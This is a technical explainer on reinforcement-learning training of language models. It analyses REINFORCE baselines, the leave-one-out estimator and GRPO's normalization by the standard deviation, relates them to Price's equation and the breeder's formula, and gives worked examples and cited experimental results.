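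The penalty for leaving a reference policy gives the neatest match. Developers often use one to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself. The penalized value of an answer is

z(a) = r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Its mean is the mean reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref). Frank studied the same structure in variational Bayes, a method for approximating how evidence should change beliefs. There the transmission term is exactly minus the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones.

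The same calculation works with reward in place of the log-likelihood. Suppose training starts at the reference policy with β = 1 and moves the policy to the selection result in the three-action example. The selection term is the rise in mean reward, 0.679, and the transmission term is −0.161, so the penalized value rises by 0.518. The transmission term reflects a real change here, because an answer's penalized value falls as its probability rises, even though the answer itself stays the same.

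But this depends on choosing penalized value as the trait. If the trait is instead something that training cannot change in a given answer, such as its length, the transmission term is zero. The penalty can then affect average length only by changing which answers gain probability, so it is part of fitness.

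## What does subtracting a baseline do?

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected REINFORCE update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. Writing s for the score and b for a constant baseline,

E[(R − b) s] = E[R s] − b E[s] = Cov(R, s)

because the score has mean zero. The baseline can differ between prompts, since the score has mean zero on every prompt, but it cannot depend on the sampled action. Using each action's own average reward as its baseline, for instance, would reduce the expected update to zero. As before, the samples must come from the policy itself.

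The usual baseline is the mean reward. Subtracting it turns a reward into something like excess fitness, which is positive for actions that do better than average. In the three-action example, the actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 4.

| Baseline | Reward minus baseline for A, B, C | Average update | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4 | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) | 3.88 |
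| Mean reward, 1.9 | −0.9, 0.1, 2.1 | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) | 0.64 |
| Least variance, 2.33 | −1.33, −0.33, 1.67 | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) | 0.53 |

The last column sums the variances of the update's three entries. With either baseline, drawing A, the worst action, lowers its logit instead of raising it.

Without a baseline, the noise also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Peng points out in *Policy Gradient* that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best but changes the gradient estimate from a finite sample. In the example, adding 10 to every reward raises the variance from 3.88 to 94.7. If the baseline also rises by 10, the variance stays the same.

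### The baseline with the least variance

The figure of 2.33 comes from minimizing the summed variance,

V(b) = E[(R − b)² |s|²] − |Cov(R, s)|²

where |s|² is the sum of the squared entries of the score. Only the first term depends on b. Setting its derivative to zero gives E[(R − b) |s|²] = 0, so the best constant baseline is

b* = E[R |s|²] / E[|s|²]

The baseline b* is an average reward that gives more weight to actions with larger scores. A softmax gives rarer actions larger scores, and here |s|² is 0.38 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.98 for C. The mean of |s|² is 0.62 and the mean of R|s|² is 1.442, so b* = 1.442/0.62 = 2.33. This is higher than the mean reward because C, the rarest action, also has the highest reward.

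In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) derived this formula for a broad class of tasks. They also showed that using any other constant b adds E[|s|²] (b − b*)² to the variance, which is 0.11 for the mean reward in the example. They concluded that the mean is a good choice when the reward and |s|² are nearly independent.

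That condition can fail badly later in training. Suppose the policy has improved and now chooses C with probability 0.8, and A and B with probability 0.1 each. The mean reward is 3.5. C's score is now small, with an |s|² of 0.06 compared with 1.46 for each of the other two, so the best baseline depends mostly on the rewards of A and B and is 1.85. The variance is 1.25 with no baseline, 1.01 with the mean as the baseline and 0.09 with the best baseline.

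With two actions, the best baseline is the average reward calculated with the actions' probabilities swapped. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit Dayan with finding this in 1990. If one action has probability 0.9 and reward 0, and the other has probability 0.1 and reward 1, the mean reward is 0.1 but the best baseline is 0.9. If each action's reward is fixed, this baseline removes the variance entirely, because both actions produce the same update.

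Weaver and Tao's own theorem concerns tasks that go on indefinitely, where each action gets credit for all later rewards, multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. As that factor approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward, because most of the rewards then arrive so long after the action that they are nearly independent of its score. In a simulated three-state system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99.

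A language model that receives one reward per answer is closer to the three-action example. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) notes that the mean reward is widely used as a baseline for such models, even though it isn't the constant that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. The mean is much easier to estimate than that constant, b*, which requires the size of each answer's gradient as well as its reward.

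### The mean of the other samples

Training has to estimate the mean reward from samples. Suppose it draws n independent answers to a prompt, with rewards rᵢ and scores sᵢ. The leave-one-out estimator compares each reward with the mean of the others:

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − mean of the other rewards) sᵢ

The other rewards are independent of sᵢ, so subtracting their mean, like subtracting a constant baseline, leaves the estimator unbiased.

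It is also the sample covariance. If r̄ is the mean of the whole group, the other rewards have mean (n r̄ − rᵢ)/(n − 1), and therefore

rᵢ − mean of the other rewards = n/(n − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄)

Substituting this into the estimator gives

1/(n − 1) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) sᵢ = 1/(n − 1) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄)

The deviations rᵢ − r̄ add up to zero, so subtracting the mean score s̄ from each score doesn't change the sum. The right-hand side is the usual unbiased estimate of a covariance, with divisor n − 1.

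Subtracting the full group mean and dividing by n gives (n − 1)/n of this. The group mean contains rᵢ/n, so subtracting it also removes 1/n of the covariance between an answer's reward and its own score. Rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 4, with a mean of 2, show the difference:

| Reward | Mean of the others | Reward minus the others' mean | Reward minus the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −1 |
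| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |

If the policy in the three-action example produced these rewards by drawing A, A, B and C, the leave-one-out estimate is (−0.67, 0, 0.67) and the group-mean estimate is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The group-mean estimate is closer to the true covariance here, but over many groups of four it averages (−0.34, 0.02, 0.32), three quarters of the right value. When all groups have the same size, a larger step size corrects for this. For groups of 16, the increase is about 7%. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends computing the leave-one-out estimator with the shared group mean and a divisor of n − 1, because this is easier to program.

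Estimating the baseline adds some noise, but not much in larger groups. The variances for the three-action example are:

| Group size | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Exact mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.243 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) popularized the method in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They trained a model to plan short tours of 20 cities, drawing several tours for each map and using each tour as part of the baseline for the others. This reached the same performance with less data. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), the same researchers measured the gradient's variance for a model of handwritten digit images. With four samples and a large set of possible codes for each image, the logarithm of the variance was 13.81 with no baseline and 7.06 with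 the leave-one-out baseline, which means the variance fell more than a hundredfold.

*Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (Titsias and Shi, 2021) traces REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline to work from 2014 and notes that it can be written as an unbiased covariance estimator. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models trained on human feedback, where it is known as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

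Leaving one out also works when a whole group of answers shares a reward. *DecompRL* (2026), which trains models to write code in separate modules, computes each answer's advantage by taking the group's score and subtracting the score the group would have had without that answer. Suppose a group of programs scores 1 if at least one of them works. If exactly one works, it gets an advantage of 1 and the others get 0, because removing any one of the others would leave the score at 1. If two work, every program gets 0, because the group would still have a working program after losing any one.

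### One baseline per prompt or one for the batch

A training batch usually contains many prompts, and some are much easier than others. The program can subtract either each prompt's own mean reward or a single mean for the whole batch. Both leave the expected update the same, apart from the small shrinkage already described, but using a single mean makes the update noisier.

The law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into parts within and between groups, shows where the extra noise comes from. With n answers per prompt, the update that uses the batch mean r̄ is the sum of two averages over prompts:

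- Within prompts: (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄ₚ) sᵢ
- Between prompts: (r̄ₚ − r̄) s̄ₚ

Here r̄ₚ and s̄ₚ are the mean reward and mean score of the answers sampled for prompt p. The within-prompt part is exactly the update that uses each prompt's own mean as the baseline. The between-prompt part would vanish in an infinitely large group, because s̄ₚ would be zero, but in a finite group s̄ₚ differs from zero by chance, and the between-prompt part multiplies that chance deviation by the difficulty of the prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes 1/n of the covariance. The between-prompt part restores nearly all of this on average, but a larger step size restores it without the added noise.

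A batch mean can leave substantial noise. Suppose again that half of all prompts give 10 extra points for every answer and that the three-action policy behaves identically on all of them. With exact means, the variance of a single sample is 49.3 with no baseline, 16.1 with the batch mean of 6.9, and 0.64 with a separate mean for each kind of prompt. Under the batch mean, every answer to the prompts with extra points scores above the baseline and every answer to the others scores below it. These errors cancel only over many samples. A batch mean is more useful when each prompt has only one answer, because there are then no other answers to the same prompt to compare it with.

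In Price's equation for a population of groups, the between-group part can matter a lot. LaGatta recounts that W. D. Hamilton used Price's mathematics in a theory of kin and group selection. Suppose that helping others leaves an animal with fewer offspring but benefits its whole group. The covariance between helping and offspring is then negative within groups, yet helping can still spread if groups with more helpers grow fast enough. Prompts cannot become more common in this way, because the training data determines how often each one appears. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes only differences between prompts, which have no effect on the expected update.

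### Subtracting the mean and dividing by it

Subtracting a baseline corresponds to only half of what Price's equation does with mean fitness, because the equation also divides by it. In the three-action example, with the old score as the trait, the selection term is the covariance between reward and score divided by the mean reward, 1.9. Adding 10 to every reward increases the divisor to 11.9, so selection raises the mean reward by only 0.11 instead of 0.68. The expected REINFORCE update stays the same. The continuous-time version of Price's equation is therefore a closer match for baselines too, since it subtracts the mean growth rate without dividing by it.

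A recent method for language models does divide by the mean. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards of 0 and 1 and gives each answer the weight

rᵢ/K − 1/N

where K of the N answers are correct. This equals (rᵢ/r̄ − 1)/N, in which rᵢ/r̄ is relative fitness within the group. With 16 answers, a correct one weighs four times as much as under plain subtraction of the group mean if 4 are correct, and 16 times as much if it is the only one. The usual proof that baselines are harmless doesn't apply here, because K depends on every answer in the group. The method instead subtracts the average score of the group, which has mean zero whatever the rewards are.

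### Effects on where training ends

Two baselines can give updates with the same mean and variance and still lead to different policies. Each update changes which actions the policy samples next, so an unlucky early sample can affect all the later ones.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that two baselines with the same variance can lead to different policies. Its example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that starts out strongly favouring the worst action. The policy was trained with the natural gradient, one sample at a time. Variance is symmetric around the minimum-variance baseline b*, so b* + 0.5 and b* − 0.5 give equally noisy updates. All 15 runs with b* + 0.5 reached the best action, but some runs with b* − 0.5 settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some with b* itself. Using the mean reward as the baseline gives higher variance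 than b*, but every run with it reached the best action, sometimes slowly.

A sampled action becomes more likely when its reward exceeds the baseline. With a low baseline, the policy therefore tends to repeat almost anything it tries, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just done, so it keeps trying other actions. The least noisy baseline, b*, can be too low. For the improved three-action policy, which chooses C 80% of the time, b* is 1.85. This is below B's reward of 2, so each draw of B makes B more likely. With the mean of 3.5 as the baseline, each draw of B makes B less likely.

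Chung and colleagues proved that there is a three-action problem where the baseline with the least variance can lead to a worse policy, while a baseline with more variance leads to the best policy with probability 1. They also trained policies on a grid of four rooms where the most valuable goal was in the furthest room. Although the paired baselines again had equal variance, the lower ones made policies settle early, sometimes without reaching any goal. Policies trained with higher baselines tended to get more reward but didn't fully converge.

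*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung et al., 2022) shows that a baseline makes a sharper difference for the natural gradient. With one sample per step, positive rewards and no baseline, training has a positive probability of converging to the wrong action. With the exact mean reward as the baseline and suitable step sizes, it converges to the best policy with probability 1. Lower variance cannot explain the difference, because the natural gradient divides by the probability of the sampled action, which makes the variance unbounded in both cases.

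Their explanation is that the baseline slows the policy's changes as it concentrates on one action. Suppose the policy keeps drawing the same mediocre action. Without a baseline, the action's logit rises by a roughly constant amount each time, and the probability of trying anything else shrinks exponentially, which can be fast enough that the policy never does. With the mean reward as the baseline, the action's advantage approaches zero as the action comes to dominate, because the mean approaches that action's own reward. The probability of trying something else then falls no faster than about 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the policy eventually tries another action with probability 1.

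This can take a long time. In one simulation, Mei and colleagues used 20 actions with very noisy rewards and started the policy with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which had a mean reward of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best. The policy needed about 8 million steps to escape.

These results are strongest for the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient takes smaller steps when a policy is nearly certain, and Chung and colleagues proved that it eventually reaches the best action in their two-action problem. In practice, it can stay near the wrong action for a long time if the baseline is too low. The covariance gives the average step from each policy, but it doesn't determine which policies occur during training.

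### Are group-relative advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that comparing answers with their group mean gives biased estimates of their advantage. They consider rewards of 0 and 1 and a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability p. The true advantage of an answer is its reward minus p, while the group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's success rate. Their theorem covers only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. In these groups, the group-relative advantage is too low on average if p is below one half and too high if p is above one half.

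With p = 0.1 and groups of 8, about 43% of groups contain no correct answer, and removing them raises the average success rate of the remaining groups from 0.1 to 0.176. The group-relative advantage is therefore too low by 0.076 on average. In the remaining groups, correct answers get an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9, and incorrect ones get −0.17 instead of −0.1.

This is compatible with the proof that the leave-one-out estimator is unbiased. Yang and colleagues state that they don't claim the group mean is biased across all groups. Uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, have zero advantages, so they contribute nothing to the update. Counting them as zeros gives the covariance times (n − 1)/n, as before.

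Leaving uniform groups out of the average changes the size of a prompt's expected update but not its direction. The expected update from a mixed group is the expected update over all groups divided by the probability that a group is mixed. For the prompt with p = 0.1, it is 0.875/0.57, or about 1.5 times the true covariance. The average update from a mixed group is therefore too large, even though each correct answer gets too little credit. A training program that replaces uniform groups with mixed ones gives very hard and very easy prompts more influence than the expected reward alone would give them.

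Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's recent success rate and adjusts the advantages according to how hard each prompt seems. It improved GRPO and related methods on five mathematics benchmarks. They attribute the improvement to removing bias, but the correction also gives more weight to hard prompts, which could help by itself. Since subtracting the group mean already gives the right direction for each prompt on average, the improvement is not good evidence that the baseline was the problem.

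## What does dividing by the standard deviation do?

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the expected update independent of the units of reward. In GRPO, where each prompt has its own standard deviation, the division also changes each prompt's weight in the update. With small groups and graded rewards, it can change which answers training favours.

Writing σ_R for the standard deviation of the reward under the policy, the expected normalized update is

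E[(R − E[R]) s] / σ_R = Cov(R, s) / σ_R = Corr(R, s) × σ_s

The last step applies to each entry of the score separately, where σ_s is that entry's standard deviation. It follows from the definition of correlation as covariance divided by both standard deviations. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes neither the correlation nor the score, so the update stays the same.

In the three-action example, σ_R is 1.136:

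| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of reward and score | −0.45 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of reward and score | −0.79 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Normalized update | −0.396 | 0.026 | 0.370 |

### The breeder's formula

Animal breeders use a formula of the same shape. Let x be the record on which they choose parents, such as weight at one year, and let g be an animal's breeding value, the part of its merit that it passes on to its offspring. If the chosen parents exceed the mean record by i standard deviations, and breeding value rises linearly with the record, the mean breeding value rises by

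response = i × Cov(x, g) / σ_x = i × Corr(x, g) × σ_g

Here i is the selection intensity, the correlation is the accuracy of selection, and σ_g is the genetic standard deviation. If breeders keep only the heaviest 10% of animals and weights are normally distributed, the intensity is 1.755. With an accuracy of 0.6 and a genetic standard deviation of 20 kg, the response is 21 kg per generation.

Normalized REINFORCE has the same form as the breeding formula, with reward in place of the record, the score in place of breeding value, and the step size in place of the selection intensity i. In both formulas, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the units of the reward or record, just as weighing the animals in pounds doesn't change which of them are the heaviest 10%. As before, REINFORCE adds the result to the parameters rather than to the mean of a trait.

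### Three meanings of selection intensity

Biologists use "selection intensity" for at least three quantities, and only one of them is the breeder's i.

- In breeding, it is the shift in a trait's mean through selection, in standard deviations of the trait. For the four plants, selection raised the mean height by 0.625 cm and the standard deviation was 1.118 cm, so the intensity was 0.56.
- In evolutionary game theory, where fitness depends on payoffs from interactions, it is a number δ that sets how much payoffs matter. A common form is fitness = 1 − δ + δ × payoff. With δ = 0, payoffs have no effect.
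- James Crow's 1958 paper on measuring selection intensities in humans used the variance of relative fitness, for which the usual name is now the opportunity for selection. The square root of this variance is the largest intensity, in the breeder's sense, that selection can exert on any trait. For the four plants it was 0.61.

A simple model of fitness connects the three. Let relative fitness depend linearly on reward:

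w = 1 + b(R − E[R])

The fitness w = 1 + b(R − mean reward) has a mean of 1, as relative fitness must. Dividing the game-theory formula by mean fitness puts it in this form, with b = δ / (1 − δ + δ × mean payoff). Selection raises the mean reward by Cov(w, R) = b σ_R². Dividing this increase by σ_R expresses it in standard deviations, which gives an intensity of selection on reward of b σ_R. The variance of w, b² σ_R², is Crow's measure.

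If b stays fixed, shrinking the rewards weakens selection. In the three-action example, treating reward as fitness means b = 1/1.9:

| | Rewards 1, 2, 4 | Rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 with the same b |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff weighting, b | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Breeder's intensity on reward, b σ_R | 0.598 | 0.060 |
| Opportunity for selection, b² σ_R² | 0.357 | 0.0036 |

Normalization sets the game theorist's intensity, b, to c/σ_R for some constant c. This keeps the breeder's intensity on reward at c whatever the rewards are, provided they vary.

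This describes a policy that multiplies its probabilities by w. When every action has its own logit, a small natural-gradient step does this and raises the mean reward by α standard deviations. A small REINFORCE step is the natural-gradient step multiplied by the Fisher matrix, and it raises the mean reward by only 0.29α standard deviations in the three-action example. With a single logit for getting a prompt right, the REINFORCE increase is α p(1 − p) standard deviations, where p is the success rate, so even normalized REINFORCE selects less intensely on very hard prompts than on medium ones.

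Genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by breeding a population of candidates, had the same device decades earlier. It goes by the name of sigma scaling, and textbooks credit it to work by Stephanie Forrest in 1985. In a common version, a candidate with score f has an expected number of offspring of

1 + (f − mean f) / (2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of scores in the population. A candidate one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.5 offspring on average, and the intensity on f is always one half. (The formula can give a negative number for a very poor candidate, so programs replace such values with a small positive one.) The aim was to stop a few good candidates from taking over early, when scores vary widely, and to keep selection going later, when the candidates have become similar.

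A genetic algorithm usually has one population and therefore one σ, so dividing by σ only changes the step size. GRPO has a separate σ for every prompt, so the division also changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

### The objective for pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The mean reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The covariance between reward and score is the gradient of the mean reward, ∇p, so in a very large group the normalized update is

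∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The division therefore gives the prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 0.1 and 10 at 0.01. The weights are symmetric around p = 0.5, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.99 also gets 10.

To find what such training maximizes, we need a function h(p) whose slope is the weight, because the chain rule gives ∇h(p) = h′(p) ∇p. That function is

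h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

since its derivative is 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)). In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), Davis and Recht derive this result in a few lines. They also show that other divisors give other objectives: dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation, for instance, gives something close to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

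Raising h(p) also raises p for a single prompt, but the two goals can conflict when there are many prompts. Raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.083 to the arcsine objective, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.020. Suppose a parameter change takes one prompt from 0.01 to 0.02 and another from 0.50 to 0.47. The average success rate falls by one percentage point, but the arcsine objective rises, so normalized training favours the change.

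Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, identify the arcsine as a variance-stabilizing transformation. A success rate estimated from n answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which depends on p. After the transformation, the standard error is about 1/√n for every p, except very close to 0 or 1. Normalized training therefore measures progress on each prompt relative to that prompt's sampling noise.

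That is a reasonable scale for comparing estimates, but that doesn't mean training should maximize it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such function over p itself. They point out that a model able to solve every prompt would maximize all of these functions at once. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best for every task. The choice matters more when a model can't solve every prompt or when training stops early.

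### Large weights and small updates

A weight of 10 doesn't mean that a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 dominates training, because ∇p is usually small for such a prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, the covariance is

∇p = p(1 − p) × (mean score of correct answers − mean score of wrong answers)

Dividing by the standard deviation replaces p(1 − p) with its square root. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the same for a single group of any size, where the normalized update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the mean scores of its correct and wrong answers.

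| Success rate | Weight from dividing | Multiplier of the difference, without dividing | Multiplier of the difference, with dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |

Prompts of medium difficulty still get the largest multiplier after the division, but by a smaller factor. The multiplier for the prompt with a success rate of 0.5 is 25 times that of the prompt at 0.01 without the division, and 5 times with it.

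Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on the Big-Math problem collection, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems. They assumed that the difference between the mean scores is the same size for every problem. Problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would then account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%.

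Normalized advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on every prompt (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026), but their distribution still depends on the success rate p. A correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to a mixture of tasks before any training and found 48% accuracy on physics and 16% on instruction following. At a success rate of 0.48, the two advantages are 1.04 and −0.96. At 0.16, they are 2.29 and −0.44, so training pushes strongly towards the few correct answers and weakly away from the many wrong ones.

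### The correction for finite groups

Actual groups contain between a few and several dozen answers, and they shrink the weight on extreme prompts considerably. If k of the G answers in a group are correct, the group's standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Uniform groups, as before, contribute nothing. The expected normalized update is still a positive multiple of ∇p, as *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for groups with both correct and wrong answers, but the weight is now

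E[√(k(G − k))] / (G p(1 − p))

where k follows a binomial distribution. For common group sizes this gives:

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Very large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 10 |

As p approaches zero, almost every group that contributes anything has exactly one correct answer, and the weight approaches √(G − 1). The weight therefore never exceeds 2.65 in groups of 8. A prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gets 1.4 times the weight of one at 0.5, rather than 5 times.

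For less extreme prompts, Bay and Yearick approximate the update from a group of size G as a fraction 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)) of the large-group update. At p = 0.5 and G = 8 this is 0.94, close to the exact value of 0.93. At p = 0.05 it is 0.67, but the exact value is 0.54, because so many groups contain no correct answer.

Programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that as this constant grows, the objective moves from the arcsine back towards p.

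### Difficulty bias and Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". To remove it, the paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the length of each answer. That division gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones, which can lead the model to write longer answers when it is wrong.

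The experiment trained the model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while reasoning performance held up. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but it shows little about dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removed both divisions at once and the clearest effect was on answer length.

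Bay and Yearick isolated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation in a simulation. Each of 6,000 prompts had its own single parameter, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, and training ran for 150 steps with groups of 8. The hardest quarter of prompts reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This supports the claim that normalization helps with hard prompts, but some of the gain may come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The separate parameters also meant that progress on one prompt could never come at the expense of another, whereas in a language model it can.

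### Graded rewards and overconfident forecasts

With pass-or-fail rewards, normalization changes the weight of each prompt but not the direction of its expected update. When rewards can take more than two values, the direction may also change, because the standard deviation then depends on which answers are in the group.

In groups of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap in reward. In the three-action example, the expected update becomes (−0.25, 0.09, 0.16), compared with a covariance of (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42). Action B's component rises from a fourteenth of C's to more than half of it, because beating A by 1 point now counts as much as beating it by 3.

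Dividing by the standard deviation can move training towards an action with a lower average reward. Suppose one action always earns 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The risky action earns 3 on average but loses 70% of direct comparisons. Normalized training with groups of two therefore moves towards the safe action, while the covariance between reward and score points towards the risky one.

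In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec found a related failure when they trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for a model that states the true probability. All the forecasts in a group were scored against the same outcome, so the standard deviation of the group's rewards depended on whether the event had occurred.

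A short calculation shows why this matters. Let the event have probability p, and suppose the model's forecasts cluster around m. Raising a forecast slightly changes the reward at a rate of 1/m if the event happens and −1/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The average rate is

p/m − (1 − p)/(1 − m)

which is zero when m = p, so training without the division settles on the true probability. But the rewards in a group are spread out in proportion to the same rates. They vary by about 1/m times the spread of the forecasts if the event happens, and by 1/(1 − m) times that spread if it doesn't. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels both factors, and what remains is proportional to

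p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This doesn't depend on m. If the event has a probability of 0.7, normalized training raises the forecast to the highest value available.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event. Under GRPO, the forecasts went to the maximum for every kind of event with a probability above one half and to the minimum for every kind less likely than that. The researchers then used results from real experiments to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

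| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy hardly differed, because it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. This is the strongest experimental case against dividing by a group's own standard deviation, because removing only that step repaired the forecasts in both settings, and the failure can be predicted from the mechanism.

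### Rewards that depend on the group

Some developers reward an answer for being different from the others in its group, to keep a model's output varied. Each answer then affects the others' rewards, so the group mean is no longer a baseline independent of the answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting this mean trains the model to produce answers that beat the others in their group, instead of improving the group as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. In a group of two, for example, both answers get the same bonus for being different, so subtracting the mean cancels the bonus and the division can't restore it.

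Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so its answers should match the distribution of opinion there. The table gives the squared distance from that distribution, which was 0.197 before training. Team-GRPO, their own method, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 |
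|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the group mean | 0.491 | 0.181 |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation | 0.508 | 0.207 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 |

The division made the result slightly worse here, but it doesn't always. In a simpler test, the model chose among four options of different quality and got a bonus for variety. The ideal policy picks the best option with probability 0.537. With groups of four, the trained model picked it with probability 0.878 without the division and 0.695 with it, so the division brought the model closer to the ideal. In calculations for groups of six, the division made almost no difference. Its effect on such rewards doesn't seem to follow a simple rule, and it can't substitute for a correct baseline.

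### When is the division worth keeping?

Whether to divide by the standard deviation depends largely on whether differences in the spread of rewards mean anything. If one grader marks out of 1 and another out of 100, the difference in spread is arbitrary, and dividing by the standard deviation makes sense. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trained several language-model agents with different roles to search for information together. Giving each role its own standard deviation helped more than giving each its own mean, probably because the roles' advantages differed more in spread than in average. Doing both worked best. Every version divided by some standard deviation, so the experiment supports using a separate one for each role but doesn't test whether to divide at all.

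Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove information that training needs about how far apart the rewards are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with one of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After normalization, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the answers in the second group are almost equally good and their differences might be grading noise. In the paper's experiment on open-ended tasks, training improved faster and reached higher rewards without the division. The version without it multiplied all advantages by 6 to compensate for its smaller updates. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which gives different parts of an answer different advantages, also reports that very small standard deviations inflated the updates and could hurt performance.

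Normalization offers some protection against grading errors, because no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), however extreme the reward. For a group of 16, the limit is 3.9. But as one reward becomes extreme, the advantages of all the others converge on the same value, as *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows. If a grader mistakenly gives one of 16 answers a million points, the other 15 all get advantages of about −0.26, so training no longer favors the good ones over the bad.

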